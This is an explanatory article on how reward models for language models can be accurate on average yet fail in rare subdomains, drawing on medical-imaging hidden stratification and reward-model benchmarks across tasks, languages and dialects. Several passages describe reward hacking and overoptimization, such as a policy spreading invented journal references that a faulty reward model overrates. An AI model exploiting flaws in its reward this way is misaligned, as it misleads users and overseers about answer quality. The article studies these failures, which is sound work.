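# Reward models that fail in rare subdomains, and the policies optimized against them

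## What is a reward model, and how can it be right on average and wrong in one place?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number estimating how good the response is. Developers of large language models use that number to pick the best of several answers or to train the language model to produce better ones. They need it because they can rarely write down in advance what makes an answer good, and people cannot read every answer that a training run produces.

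A reward model's score is only an estimate, and its errors can cluster. The model may agree with people on nine comparisons in ten and still get most comparisons wrong in one language, one type of task or one style of answer. A recognizable subset of prompts or responses like these is called a subdomain. A language model optimized against the faulty score may exploit the subdomain, neglect it, or never reach it.

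### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) presented OpenAI's InstructGPT models and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) its familiar form. OpenAI first fine-tuned a pretrained language model on answers written by hired labelers. Labelers then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI fitted a reward model to all the pairs of responses in those rankings. Finally, it trained the language model to earn high scores from the reward model.

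A single pair of answers provides very little information. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from the public dataset PRISM. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator prefers the second answer, and the data record that preference but not the reason for it.

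To get from such verdicts to a score, developers usually rely on a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for two responses, and r(x, y) for the score. The formula then gives the probability that a person prefers y₁:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance each way, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the observed verdicts become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of this quantity, the Bradley-Terry loss, over all pairs:

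loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. In the second case, the next update pushes the two scores toward the right order. The reward model is normally a language model with one part replaced. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, describes the replacement as a small linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token of the response into one number.

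The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another on which response was better about 73% of the time, so some of a reward model's test error reflects disagreement among humans.

Much current training replaces the reward model with something else, such as an ordinary language model prompted to act as a judge, or a program that checks a mathematical answer or tests a piece of code. Rubrics fall between the two. In the medical, legal and financial tasks that *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) used for training, each prompt comes with a list of weighted criteria. A judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the weighted sum becomes the reward. Judges and verifiers have their own weaknesses, but like a reward model, they turn a response into a number that an optimizer then tries to increase.

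### Two ways to optimize against the score

For any prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses, so it can be treated as a policy. The model before optimization is the reference policy, and we can measure how far the optimized policy has moved from it.

The proxy reward is the score being optimized. The gold reward is the quality that score should track, and in the formal setup of *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), nobody ever observes it. Experimenters therefore need a stand-in for it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to label comparisons, then trained smaller proxy models on those labels. This let them measure both rewards at every stage of optimization.

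Best-of-n is the simpler of the two methods. The system draws n responses from the policy, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. No parameter of the language model changes. Reinforcement learning does change the parameters: the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more probable, over and over. To keep the policy from wandering off, developers commonly subtract a penalty and maximize

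average proxy reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/q) over responses drawn from the optimized policy, where p is a response's probability under that policy and q is its probability under the reference policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical policies are 0 nats apart. If the optimized policy drops responses that make up half of the reference policy's probability and keeps the rest in their old proportions, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The coefficient β is the penalty per nat.

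For best-of-n, the standard formula for the distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 3.2 nats for 64 draws and only about 10 even for the 60,000 draws that Gao and colleagues tried. In their experiments, gold reward rose at first and later fell while proxy reward kept rising, a pattern known as overoptimization.

### The arithmetic of a good average

The usual test of a reward model is ranking accuracy: the share of held-out pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. Suppose that 1% of the test pairs come from one subdomain, that the reward model orders 30% of those correctly, and that it orders 90% of the others correctly. Its total accuracy is

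0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 90% = 89.4%

Without the bad subdomain, overall accuracy would be 90%. The subdomain lowers it by only 0.6 percentage points, even though an accuracy of 30% there means that the reward model scores the worse response higher in most pairs. On a test of 1,000 pairs, chance alone moves overall accuracy by about one percentage point in either direction. The subdomain would contribute ten pairs, seven of them wrong, among roughly 106 errors overall. Someone reading through the errors without knowing what to look for could easily miss those seven.

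A worse failure would be hardly any easier to detect, because total accuracy would still be 89.1% if the reward model got every pair in the subdomain wrong. The drop equals the subdomain's share of the test multiplied by the gap in accuracy, so a 1% subdomain can never lower total accuracy by more than one point. The training loss is also an average, so a subdomain with 1% of the training pairs contributes only 1% of the terms. Medical imaging researchers encountered the same problem earlier and called it hidden stratification, a term that *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language models.

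The average also describes the wrong set of responses. Test pairs usually come from existing models, but a policy trained against the reward model produces different responses, some of which were rare or absent in the preference data. Liu and colleagues, discussing reward hacking (the exploitation of flaws in a reward), point out that good accuracy on the old distribution does not guarantee good accuracy on the new one.

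Plesner and colleagues found that a judge's agreement with reference judges can be only loosely related to the score of the policy trained on its rewards. They trained copies of one 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using different judges to supply the reward. GPT oss 20B agreed more closely with the reference judges than Grok 4.20 did, but its policy scored 0.37 and Grok's scored 0.46. The experiment does not identify which errors made the difference. Agreement was still useful for spotting very weak judges.

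### Rare prompts and rare responses

A local failure can sit on either side of the reward model's input, and optimization treats the two sides very differently.

A reward model can be wrong on rare prompts. The InstructGPT dataset, for example, was more than 96% English. A user of a system trained on such data might ask, in Welsh, how to appeal a parking fine. The reward model has seen almost no Welsh comparisons, so it might score a fluent answer with the wrong deadline above a plain answer with the right one. Any response to this question, however ordinary, may get a misleading score because questions like it are rare in the training data.

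A reward model can also fail on rare responses to common prompts. For example, a user asks in English what to do about back pain, as thousands of others have. Nearly all of the reference policy's answers are sensible advice, which the reward model ranks accurately. Once in several thousand draws, though, the policy ends its answer with a list of invented journal references. The preference data contained almost no answers like that but many careful answers with real references, and the reward model scores the answer with the invented list above all the others. The same thing could happen with a question about tax or gardening.

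The difference matters because optimization changes a policy's responses but not its prompts. If one user in a hundred writes in Welsh, that stays true however much the policy is optimized, and the direct damage stays within that 1% of conversations. But an answer style that starts out in one of several thousand responses can spread to a large share of all conversations if the proxy reward favors it.

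Research on reward models makes the same distinction under other names. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) calls them prompt shift, where the test prompts differ from the training prompts, and response shift, where the prompts are similar to those in training but the responses come from a different source. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured the two separately in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took a reward model that scores English summaries and machine-translated the texts, the summaries, or both into French, Spanish and German.

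| Text to summarize (prompt) | Summaries (responses) | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Unfamiliar responses reduced the reward model's accuracy more than three times as much as unfamiliar prompts did. The model was also overconfident about the translated summaries, since its accuracy fell further than its confidence. These results come from one small reward model from 2023 and one artificial kind of unfamiliarity, so the sizes of the drops are weak evidence about current reward models. Varying prompts and responses separately is still a good way to test current models, because varying both together wouldn't show which one caused a drop.

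Errors on rare responses also have less effect on an average. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-n selects almost exclusively from the top of the score range. With 64 draws, about half of the responses it returns come from the highest-scoring 1% of what the policy produces. A defect confined to that 1% can therefore strongly affect the quality of the output while barely changing ordinary accuracy figures.

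### Which errors change the order

Errors also differ in direction. A reward model can overrate a bad response or underrate a good one. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested language models as judges of whether an AI agent's long run of actions had succeeded, and found that every model erred mostly in one direction. Some flagged correct runs as failures, while others missed real failures.

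Some errors do nothing at all. Suppose the reward model scores every Welsh answer 5 points too low. Within any one prompt the differences between scores are unchanged, so best-of-n returns the same response as before. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is unchanged as well. That ideal policy has the form

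new probability of y = reference probability of y × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. A constant added to every score for that prompt multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, and the factor cancels. The Bradley-Terry loss cannot detect such an offset either, since it contains only differences. The offset would mislead only someone who compared raw scores across prompts, for instance to throw out low-scoring training examples.

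Shrinking the differences is more harmful. If all score gaps on Welsh prompts were half their proper size, the order of the answers would stay the same, so best-of-n would be unaffected. But the exponential in the formula would favor the better answers less, and reinforcement learning would improve the policy less on those prompts.

The serious errors are those that put responses to the same prompt in the wrong order, and even these are not interchangeable. Suppose that best-of-4 has drawn responses A, B, C and D, with gold rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and that three different faulty reward models score them:

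| Scores | A | B | C | D | Pairs in the right order | Response kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 of 6 | A |
| All scores 5 too low | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | 6 of 6 | A |
| D overrated | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 of 6 | D |
| A underrated | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 6 | B |

The last two reward models both have 50% ranking accuracy, but one leads to the worst available response and the other to the second best.

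In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) object to ranking accuracy because it counts every misordered pair alike. Using a simplified policy and a single prompt, they classify errors by their effect on reinforcement learning. A high score for a bad response can be harmful, as one would expect. A low score for a mediocre response can help, because the policy might otherwise settle on that response and take a very long time to find a better one. They also prove that wrong scores on sufficiently improbable responses barely change the outcome of a training run of fixed length.

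That last result seems to conflict with the invented references and the defective top percentile, where something very rare takes over the output. Both can be true, since they involve different optimizers, different amounts of optimization and different degrees of rarity. It is hard to tell which situation a given reward model is in, and so when a small region of error will become a visible behavior of the policy.

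## What did medical imaging show about failures hidden by a good average?

Local errors are easier to study in medical imaging than in language, because a classifier scores an X-ray for one disease and a radiologist can then check the image to see what kind of case it got wrong. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) did this for several classifiers with good average performance. Their term "hidden stratification" refers to the different kinds of case within a single label. For example, "lung cancer" covers tumors that differ in density and location, but a dataset may record only that there is a cancer. A longer paper with the same title (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) added controlled experiments on ordinary photographs.

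### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

The most serious example is pneumothorax, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. On an X-ray, the drain is much easier to see than a small pneumothorax.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a reproduction of a well-known classifier for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They measured its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A reward model's ranking accuracy is a similar measure, but it compares pairs of responses instead of pairs of X-rays.

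The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, which matched the published result. A radiologist then reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The radiologist labeled the test images for drains, and the AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. The network's positive predictions were correct 90% of the time when a drain was present and 60% of the time when there was none.

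A patient with a drain is already being treated and is in little danger, but an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. The network therefore did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, and a regulator who saw only the overall score of 0.87 would have had no reason to suspect it.

The radiologist found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set, but that figure is less certain than the gap in performance. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) used other annotations of the same collection, covering 3,543 pneumothorax cases, and found drains in 49.5% of the men and 42.8% of the women. If all three AUCs were calculated using the same X-rays without pneumothorax, the overall AUC is a weighted average of the other two, and a value of 0.87 implies drains in about 59% of cases. On any of these estimates, the group without drains was far larger than the 1%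 subdomain in the earlier arithmetic, and it stayed hidden because nobody had recorded the drains.

The same researchers found smaller gaps for hip fractures and larger ones in MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays that radiologists labeled normal or abnormal. For hip fractures, they reported sensitivity, the share of real cases the model detects.

| Task | Kind of case | Share of positive cases | Result for this kind | Overall result |
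|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | Drain visible | 80% | AUC 0.94 | AUC 0.87 |
| Pneumothorax | No drain | 20% | AUC 0.77 | AUC 0.87 |
| Hip fracture | Subtle | 6% | Sensitivity 0.900 | Sensitivity 0.981 |
| Hip fracture | Cervical (in the neck of the thigh bone) | 13% | Sensitivity 0.911 | Sensitivity 0.981 |
| Abnormal bone or joint | Metal hardware | 11% | AUC 0.98 | AUC 0.91 |
| Abnormal bone or joint | Degenerative joint disease | 43% | AUC 0.76 | AUC 0.91 |

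The hip fracture results are the weakest evidence here. The test set had only 38 subtle fractures, and the model missed about four of them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues add that sensitivity at the chosen threshold differed significantly between fracture types, but AUC did not.

### Why a group of cases fails

The bone and joint results show that rarity alone doesn't make a model fail on a type of abnormality. The model detected metal hardware almost perfectly, even though hardware accounted for only 11% of the abnormal cases and the original labels had missed 15% of it. Degenerative joint disease was the most common abnormality but had the worst AUC.

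Oakden-Rayner and colleagues proposed four causes, which can combine: few examples, inaccurate labels, features that are hard to see, and spurious correlates, which tend to accompany the right answer but aren't the reason for it. Metal is denser than anything else on an X-ray, so a network can learn to recognize it from few examples. Joint wear is faint, and radiologists may leave it out of their reports because it rarely matters. The MURA labels came from radiologists' routine work and marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, so a large share of the worn joints were labeled normal in training.

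The 2020 paper tested two of the causes on CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small photographs sorted into 20 broad classes with five subclasses each. The researchers trained a network to recognize only the broad classes. Although the subclasses were equally common, accuracy on some was more than 30 points below the average for their class. The researchers then removed three quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training data. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. Inaccurate labels had a similar effect. When the researchers gave random labels to a quarter of the mountain pictures, accuracy fell by 17 points on mountains and by 5 points on the broad class that includes them.

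For faint features and spurious correlates, the original evidence was only observational. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, later created a spurious correlate on purpose by training pneumothorax classifiers on data in which medical devices usually appeared in images without disease. The resulting accuracy gap between images with and without a device could be 10 points or more.

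Olesen and colleagues found that their classifiers gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax, so drains led to false alarms as well as easy successes. Drains also seemed to explain most of the difference in the classifiers' performance between men and women. In one collection, 23.0% of the men without pneumothorax had drains, compared with 14.7% of the women without it. When the researchers balanced the test set for drains, the difference between the sexes was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that a gap between two recorded groups can come from an unrecorded feature.

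More pretraining has not removed the shortcut. Li, Dapamede and colleagues tested eight large pretrained image models in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) and found that the models still used chest tubes as a cue for pneumothorax. In the data for that task, about 74% of the positive cases had a tube, compared with 11% of the negative ones. But a classifier can avoid the problem. Seah, Tang and colleagues, including Oakden-Rayner, tested a commercial network on 2,557 chest studies in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021). Its AUC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981, and it did not do meaningfully worse in any of the subgroups they had chosen, including those defined by drains. It may still do worse in subgroups they did not test.

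### Three ways to look for a hidden group

Seah and colleagues used schema completion, which is Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' term for having experts write a fuller list of subclasses in advance and label the test set accordingly. The hip and MURA results also came from this method. A professional body could agree on such a list, and every developer could then report results for each entry. But the list covers only the subclasses the experts thought of. Labeling is slow and expensive, and a new treatment or disease can make the list obsolete.

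In error auditing, an expert reads through the model's mistakes and looks for something they have in common, which is how the radiologist noticed the missing drains. The expert doesn't need a list but has to recognize the pattern, and a small group produces very few errors to recognize it from.

The third method, algorithmic measurement, automates the search. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into k clusters around k centers, on the network's internal features for the test images. They tried two to five clusters, looked for pairs of clusters with very different error rates, and then checked whether the known subclasses fell into different clusters.

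| Broad class | Subclass | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | Drain visible | 17% | 84% |
| Carnivores (photographs) | Bears | 36% | 6% |
| Outdoor scenes (photographs) | Forest | 36% | 8% |
| Household objects (photographs) | Lamps | 28% | 12% |
| Abnormal bone or joint | Metal hardware | 29% | 26% |
| Abnormal bone or joint | Degenerative joint disease | 12% | 8% |

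Clustering separated the X-rays with drains very well but separated almost nothing on MURA, even though the AUCs for hardware and degenerative disease were 0.22 apart. Clustering can find a group only if its members lie close together in the features the program uses. The successes were also easier to recognize than they would be in practice, because the researchers already knew which subclasses to check. Someone without that knowledge would have two groups of X-rays and would still need to work out what distinguished them.

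### Finding groups without metadata

Newer methods, often called slice discovery, mostly refine the clustering. Domino, from 2022, takes features from a separate pretrained model and combines them with the classifier's own predictions. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, simplified it so that it could form groups without diagnoses or patient records. In their version, an image's weight in group j is proportional to

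P(group j) × P(features | group j) × P(prediction | group j)^γ

With γ = 0, the groups depend only on what the images look like. Larger values produce groups of images that the classifier treats alike, and the researchers used γ = 10 for chest X-rays. Measuring the classifier's accuracy on each group still requires diagnoses.

They first tested the method on X-rays to which they had added two artificial marks, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, both correlated with disease. The method had no information about either mark, but the groups it found reproduced the differences in accuracy that the marks caused. On real skin images, it found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which the classifier was only 5% accurate. The classifier must have called well over 600 of those benign lesions malignant.

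*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) compared discovered groups with groups taken from patient records. It used 223,228 chest X-rays and a classifier that detected enlarged hearts with an overall accuracy of 0.87. Across the recorded groups, which included sex, age, race and viewing angle, accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 and sensitivity from 0.39 to 0.60. Across the 15 discovered groups, accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 and sensitivity from 0.10 to 0.98.

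Those wider ranges somewhat overstate the advantage. In the group with 0.61 accuracy, sensitivity was 0.98 and specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, was 0.02, because the classifier had called almost every image diseased. The clustering uses the classifier's predictions, so by design it tends to group such images together. Some discovered groups were also small, and small groups vary more by chance. It is fairer to compare how many groups showed a statistically significant difference. Accuracy differed significantly from that of the remaining images in 11 of the 15 discovered groups and 8 of the 17 recorded ones.

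Still, the method found failures that the records did not show. In a group made up largely of men with a high body mass index, the classifier detected only about 10% of the enlarged hearts, with a margin of error of 10 points. Its sensitivity was 48% for men overall and 47% for very obese patients, so checking either category alone would not have revealed the problem. Two other groups, both with many tubes and other support devices, differed by 24 points in sensitivity, and nothing in the records explained the difference.

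One discovered group contained many images showing pacemakers. Retraining the classifier with Group DRO, which minimizes the error on the worst group, raised balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on pacemaker cases from 70.0% to 73.2%. However, the evaluation used only 200 annotated images.

How well discovery methods find a failing group depends on why the group fails. Liu and colleagues planted three kinds of failure in chest X-ray classifiers and ran Domino on the results. They counted how many of the ten images that belonged most clearly to a discovered group came from the planted one. Their baseline was the planted group's share of all errors, which is roughly what someone would see by looking through the errors without clustering.

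| Planted cause | Clustering on image features | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlate | 57% | 47% |
| Few training examples | 62% | 30% |
| Inaccurate labels | 67% | 67% |

Clustering helped most with undertrained groups and did not help with inaccurate labels. Adding text reports and metadata improved some of these results, especially for the undertrained group, but in that case the metadata recorded the feature that defined the group. The planted group also made up 20% of each 300-image test set. A 1% group would have had three images, too few to form a cluster.

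The features used to group images also matter. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* that a network's internal features may lack the irregularities that make it fail, because training encourages it to ignore differences that are irrelevant to its task. They instead grouped X-rays by frequency spectrum, the balance of coarse and fine detail. For one disease in one collection, the worst spectral group had an AUC of 0.645, while groups based on age, sex and view all stayed between 0.82 and 0.86. Chance may explain part of the drop, since this was the worst of several groups, but spectral groups also varied more than random groups of the same size and disease share.

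CAPRA, the system in *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), is a compromise between clustering and schema completion. It predicts attributes such as age and image quality from the image and uses a small set with real metadata to calibrate those predictions. On retinal photographs, its groups agreed 83.3% of the time with the attribute most closely tied to failure, compared with 37.6% for clustering on image features. On chest X-rays, its agreement was 70.5%, slightly lower than that of image clustering. Its groups have readable names, but someone has to choose the attributes first, so it can miss failures tied to an attribute nobody chose.

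### What carries over to reward models

Nearly all of this applies to rare prompts. Prompts, like patients, come from outside the system, and a developer can label test prompts by language or topic, read through the reward model's errors, or cluster them. The four causes have counterparts too. There may be few comparisons in Welsh, or labelers may be unable to judge a legal answer. A wrong deadline in a fluent paragraph is as easy to overlook as a faint fracture. But finding the failing group may be harder than in radiology, because human labelers often disagree about which response is better, and clustering helped Liu and colleagues least when labels were inaccurate.

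The list of references in the earlier back pain example plays the same role as the chest drain, since it tends to accompany careful answers without making them careful. The difference from imaging is that a policy optimized against a reward model that overrates reference lists will produce more of them. A classifier that overrates drains doesn't put drains into patients, so its errors are limited to the X-rays it is given.

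In the X-ray study, the most dangerous mistakes were low scores for sick patients without a chest drain. But when a policy is optimized against a reward model, a high score for a bad answer can do more damage than a low score for a good one.

All three detection methods also have trouble finding rare responses, because they examine a fixed test set. A response style that appears once in several thousand draws will probably be missing from that set, so the methods can't measure errors on it. To find such a failure before users do, developers have to draw responses from the optimized policy, or take the highest-scoring ones from a very large sample, and have people judge them.

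## In which subdomains are reward models weakest, and do their test scores predict the policy?

A fixed test set can measure failures only in the subdomains its designers thought to include. Public benchmarks for reward models already report separate scores for math, code, safety, instruction following and 23 languages, and other studies have tested dialects and mentions of race or gender. Scores differ a lot between subdomains, and some reward models with respectable averages do worse than chance on code.

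### Strong and weak tasks

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of the domains, the reward model scores four responses to each prompt, only one of them good, and passes if it gives the good one the highest score. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A reward model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives the right answers similar scores.

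The table shows the 2025 scores of three systems: the reward model with the highest average, another reward model with very uneven scores, and an ordinary language model used as a judge.

| Domain | Prompts | Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8B) | QRM-Gemma-2 (27B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6 | 78.5 | 75.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 66.3 | 37.2 | 61.9 |
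| Math | 183 | 77.6 | 70.0 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7 | 95.8 | 88.1 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 495 | 98.4 | 95.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | 81.2 | 83.2 | 81.1 |
| Average of the six | | 84.1 | 76.7 | 79.5 |

All three did worst on precise instruction following. Each prompt in that domain includes a constraint, such as answering without the letter u, and a program checks which response obeys it. Among the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list, scores in this domain ranged from 66.3 to 35.0, and the lowest was only ten points above guessing. Labelers can easily overlook a stray u in an otherwise good paragraph, so reward models probably learn little about such constraints from ordinary preference data.

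The benchmark's average makes this weakness easier to see because it weights all six domains equally, although precise instruction following has fewer than a tenth of the prompts. If every prompt counted equally, QRM-Gemma-2's average would rise from 76.7 to 83.0.

Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models to find out where the differences come from. One public collection of preference data helped most with focus and safety, another helped most with factuality, and combining them gave a better average score than either alone. In math, the choice of data showed no clear trend, and the starting model mattered far more. Reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, from a family known to be good at math, beat reward models ten times as large built on Llama. So more preference data may not fix a weak subdomain if the underlying language model can't distinguish right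 answers from wrong ones.

Reward models scored even lower on code in an earlier benchmark. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), part of which uses problems with checkable answers in five subjects. Each test pair contains a right and a wrong answer from the same language model to the same problem, so guessing gives 50%. InternLM2-7B averaged 60% over the five subjects but got only 44% on code. Nemotron-4-340B, a far larger reward model, averaged 61% and got 49% on code. Graduate-level science was hard for every reward model, with scores between 53% and 59%.

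A result below 50% suggests that something pulls the reward model toward the wrong answer, and length is a plausible candidate. Frick and colleagues included a baseline that always picks the longer response. It agreed with people on about 60% of everyday comparisons but picked the working program only 31% of the time. A reward model that has learned people's general preference for longer answers would apply it to code too, where the shorter program was usually the right one. Length would then be a misleading cue, as chest drains were in the X-ray study.

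Frick and colleagues also ran best-of-n with each reward model, using up to 32 answers per problem. On code, many of the reward models were overoptimized, meaning that beyond some point, drawing more programs lowered the share of chosen programs that worked.

### Why rare subdomains escape

Code and math are large enough subjects to get a column of their own. Most subdomains are not. Suppose that one of them accounts for 0.5% of what users ask. A random sample as large as RewardBench 2 would contain about nine of its prompts. For an accuracy of p measured on n independent cases, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly

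1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The table applies the formula to a subdomain where the reward model gets 60% right.

| Cases from the subdomain | Margin of error | Random prompts needed at 0.5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | ±32 points | 1,800 |
| 30 | ±17.5 points | 6,000 |
| 100 | ±9.6 points | 20,000 |
| 369 | ±5 points | 73,800 |

With nine cases, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 28% to 92%, which on a four-way test ranges from near chance to excellent. Thirty cases would still not separate a mediocre reward model from a good one. Even scores in the benchmark's named domains are somewhat uncertain. For example, QRM-Gemma-2's score of 37.2 comes from 160 prompts and has a margin of error of about 7.5 points.

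Checking many small subdomains at once can produce false alarms. If a reward model's true accuracy is 80% in each of 100 subdomains, and each subdomain is tested on 30 cases, about one will show an accuracy of 60% or lower by chance. Evaluators need to test that subdomain on fresh cases before concluding that the reward model is weak there.

A weakness is easier to test for when the developer suspects a particular subdomain. A developer who suspects that a reward model is weak in Greek can translate an existing benchmark instead of waiting for Greek prompts to turn up in a random sample. This produces thousands of Greek prompts, each paired with an English original of the same difficulty.

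### Languages and dialects

For *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) machine-translated RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, into 23 languages. They had people check the translations and removed prompts that contained serious errors or depended on English. Roughly 2,900 comparisons remained per language, enough to measure accuracy to within about two percentage points.

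The 25 selected models were of three types. Classifiers are the usual kind of reward model, and generative models are language models used as judges. Implicit reward models are policies trained directly on preference pairs, whose probabilities can serve as scores. Generative models scored about 3% lower on average in other languages than in English, and the worst of them scored 6% lower. For the other two types, the drop was more than 8% on average and up to 13%.

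The average over languages conceals larger differences:

| Model | Type | Best language | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Generative | French, 85.2 | Persian, 81.9 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Classifier | Spanish, 79.8 | Hebrew, 64.0 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Classifier | Portuguese, 75.5 | Greek, 60.5 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | Implicit | German, 73.6 | Persian, 57.5 |

Reward models differ in which languages they are weak in. BTRM scored 70.3 in Hebrew, where URM did worst, so one reward model's results are a poor guide to which languages another will handle badly. URM's losses were also concentrated in certain tasks, averaging 20.8 points across languages on everyday chat but only 3.4 on safety. It may therefore be much less accurate on everyday chat in Hebrew than either its Hebrew score or its chat score suggests.

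Some of the loss may come from the translations, since Gureja and colleagues found that better translations raised the scores. But the 23 languages are mostly large ones, and reward models did better in languages with plenty of training data. They could well do worse in a smaller language such as Welsh, which was not included, than in any language in the table.

Accuracy gaps are smaller for dialects. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They removed the programming examples from RewardBench and used grammar and spelling rules to rewrite the remaining 1,843 comparisons in African American Language. All 17 reward models were less accurate on the rewritten comparisons. The average drop was 4 percentage points and the largest was 7, and 12 of the 17 drops were statistically significant.

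In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model preferred the refusal when the request was in mainstream English, but it preferred the response that supplied the number when the request was worded "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The rewritten text is a weak point of the study, because speakers of the dialect had rated the output of the spelling rules in earlier tests as faithful in meaning but only moderately natural. Mire and colleagues therefore also compared scores on 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions. Every reward model scored the mainstream version higher on the rule-made texts, but 11 of the 17 scored the dialect version higher on the human-written ones, mostly by a small margin. The two results are hard to compare because the human-written texts had no prompts, which is an unusual input for a reward model. Still, some of the apparent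 penalty for the dialect may be a penalty for awkward rewriting.

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) suggests that reward models don't penalize African American English uniformly. It gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in mainstream and African American English, each with the same correct answer. Average scores were 0.43 points higher for the mainstream version on algorithm problems, but 0.08 and 0.14 points higher for the African American version on logic and planning problems, respectively. For all ten models, which version scored higher depended on the topic. All the differences were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. A developer who tested only one topic could therefore get the direction of the bias wrong for others.

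### Scores that shift with the person asking

The shifts Elle measured may not affect a policy at all. The prompt changed while the answer stayed the same, so the shifts could be constant offsets like the one in the earlier Welsh example, and constant offsets don't affect best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

The same doubt applies to *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025), in which eight reward models scored 16,000 real abstracts of scientific papers from eight fields. Every reward model's average scores differed significantly between fields. The researchers treat this as unfairness toward the people who work in the lower-scoring fields, assuming that abstracts are equally good in every field. But the result doesn't show that any reward model ranks two economics abstracts less accurately than two physics abstracts.

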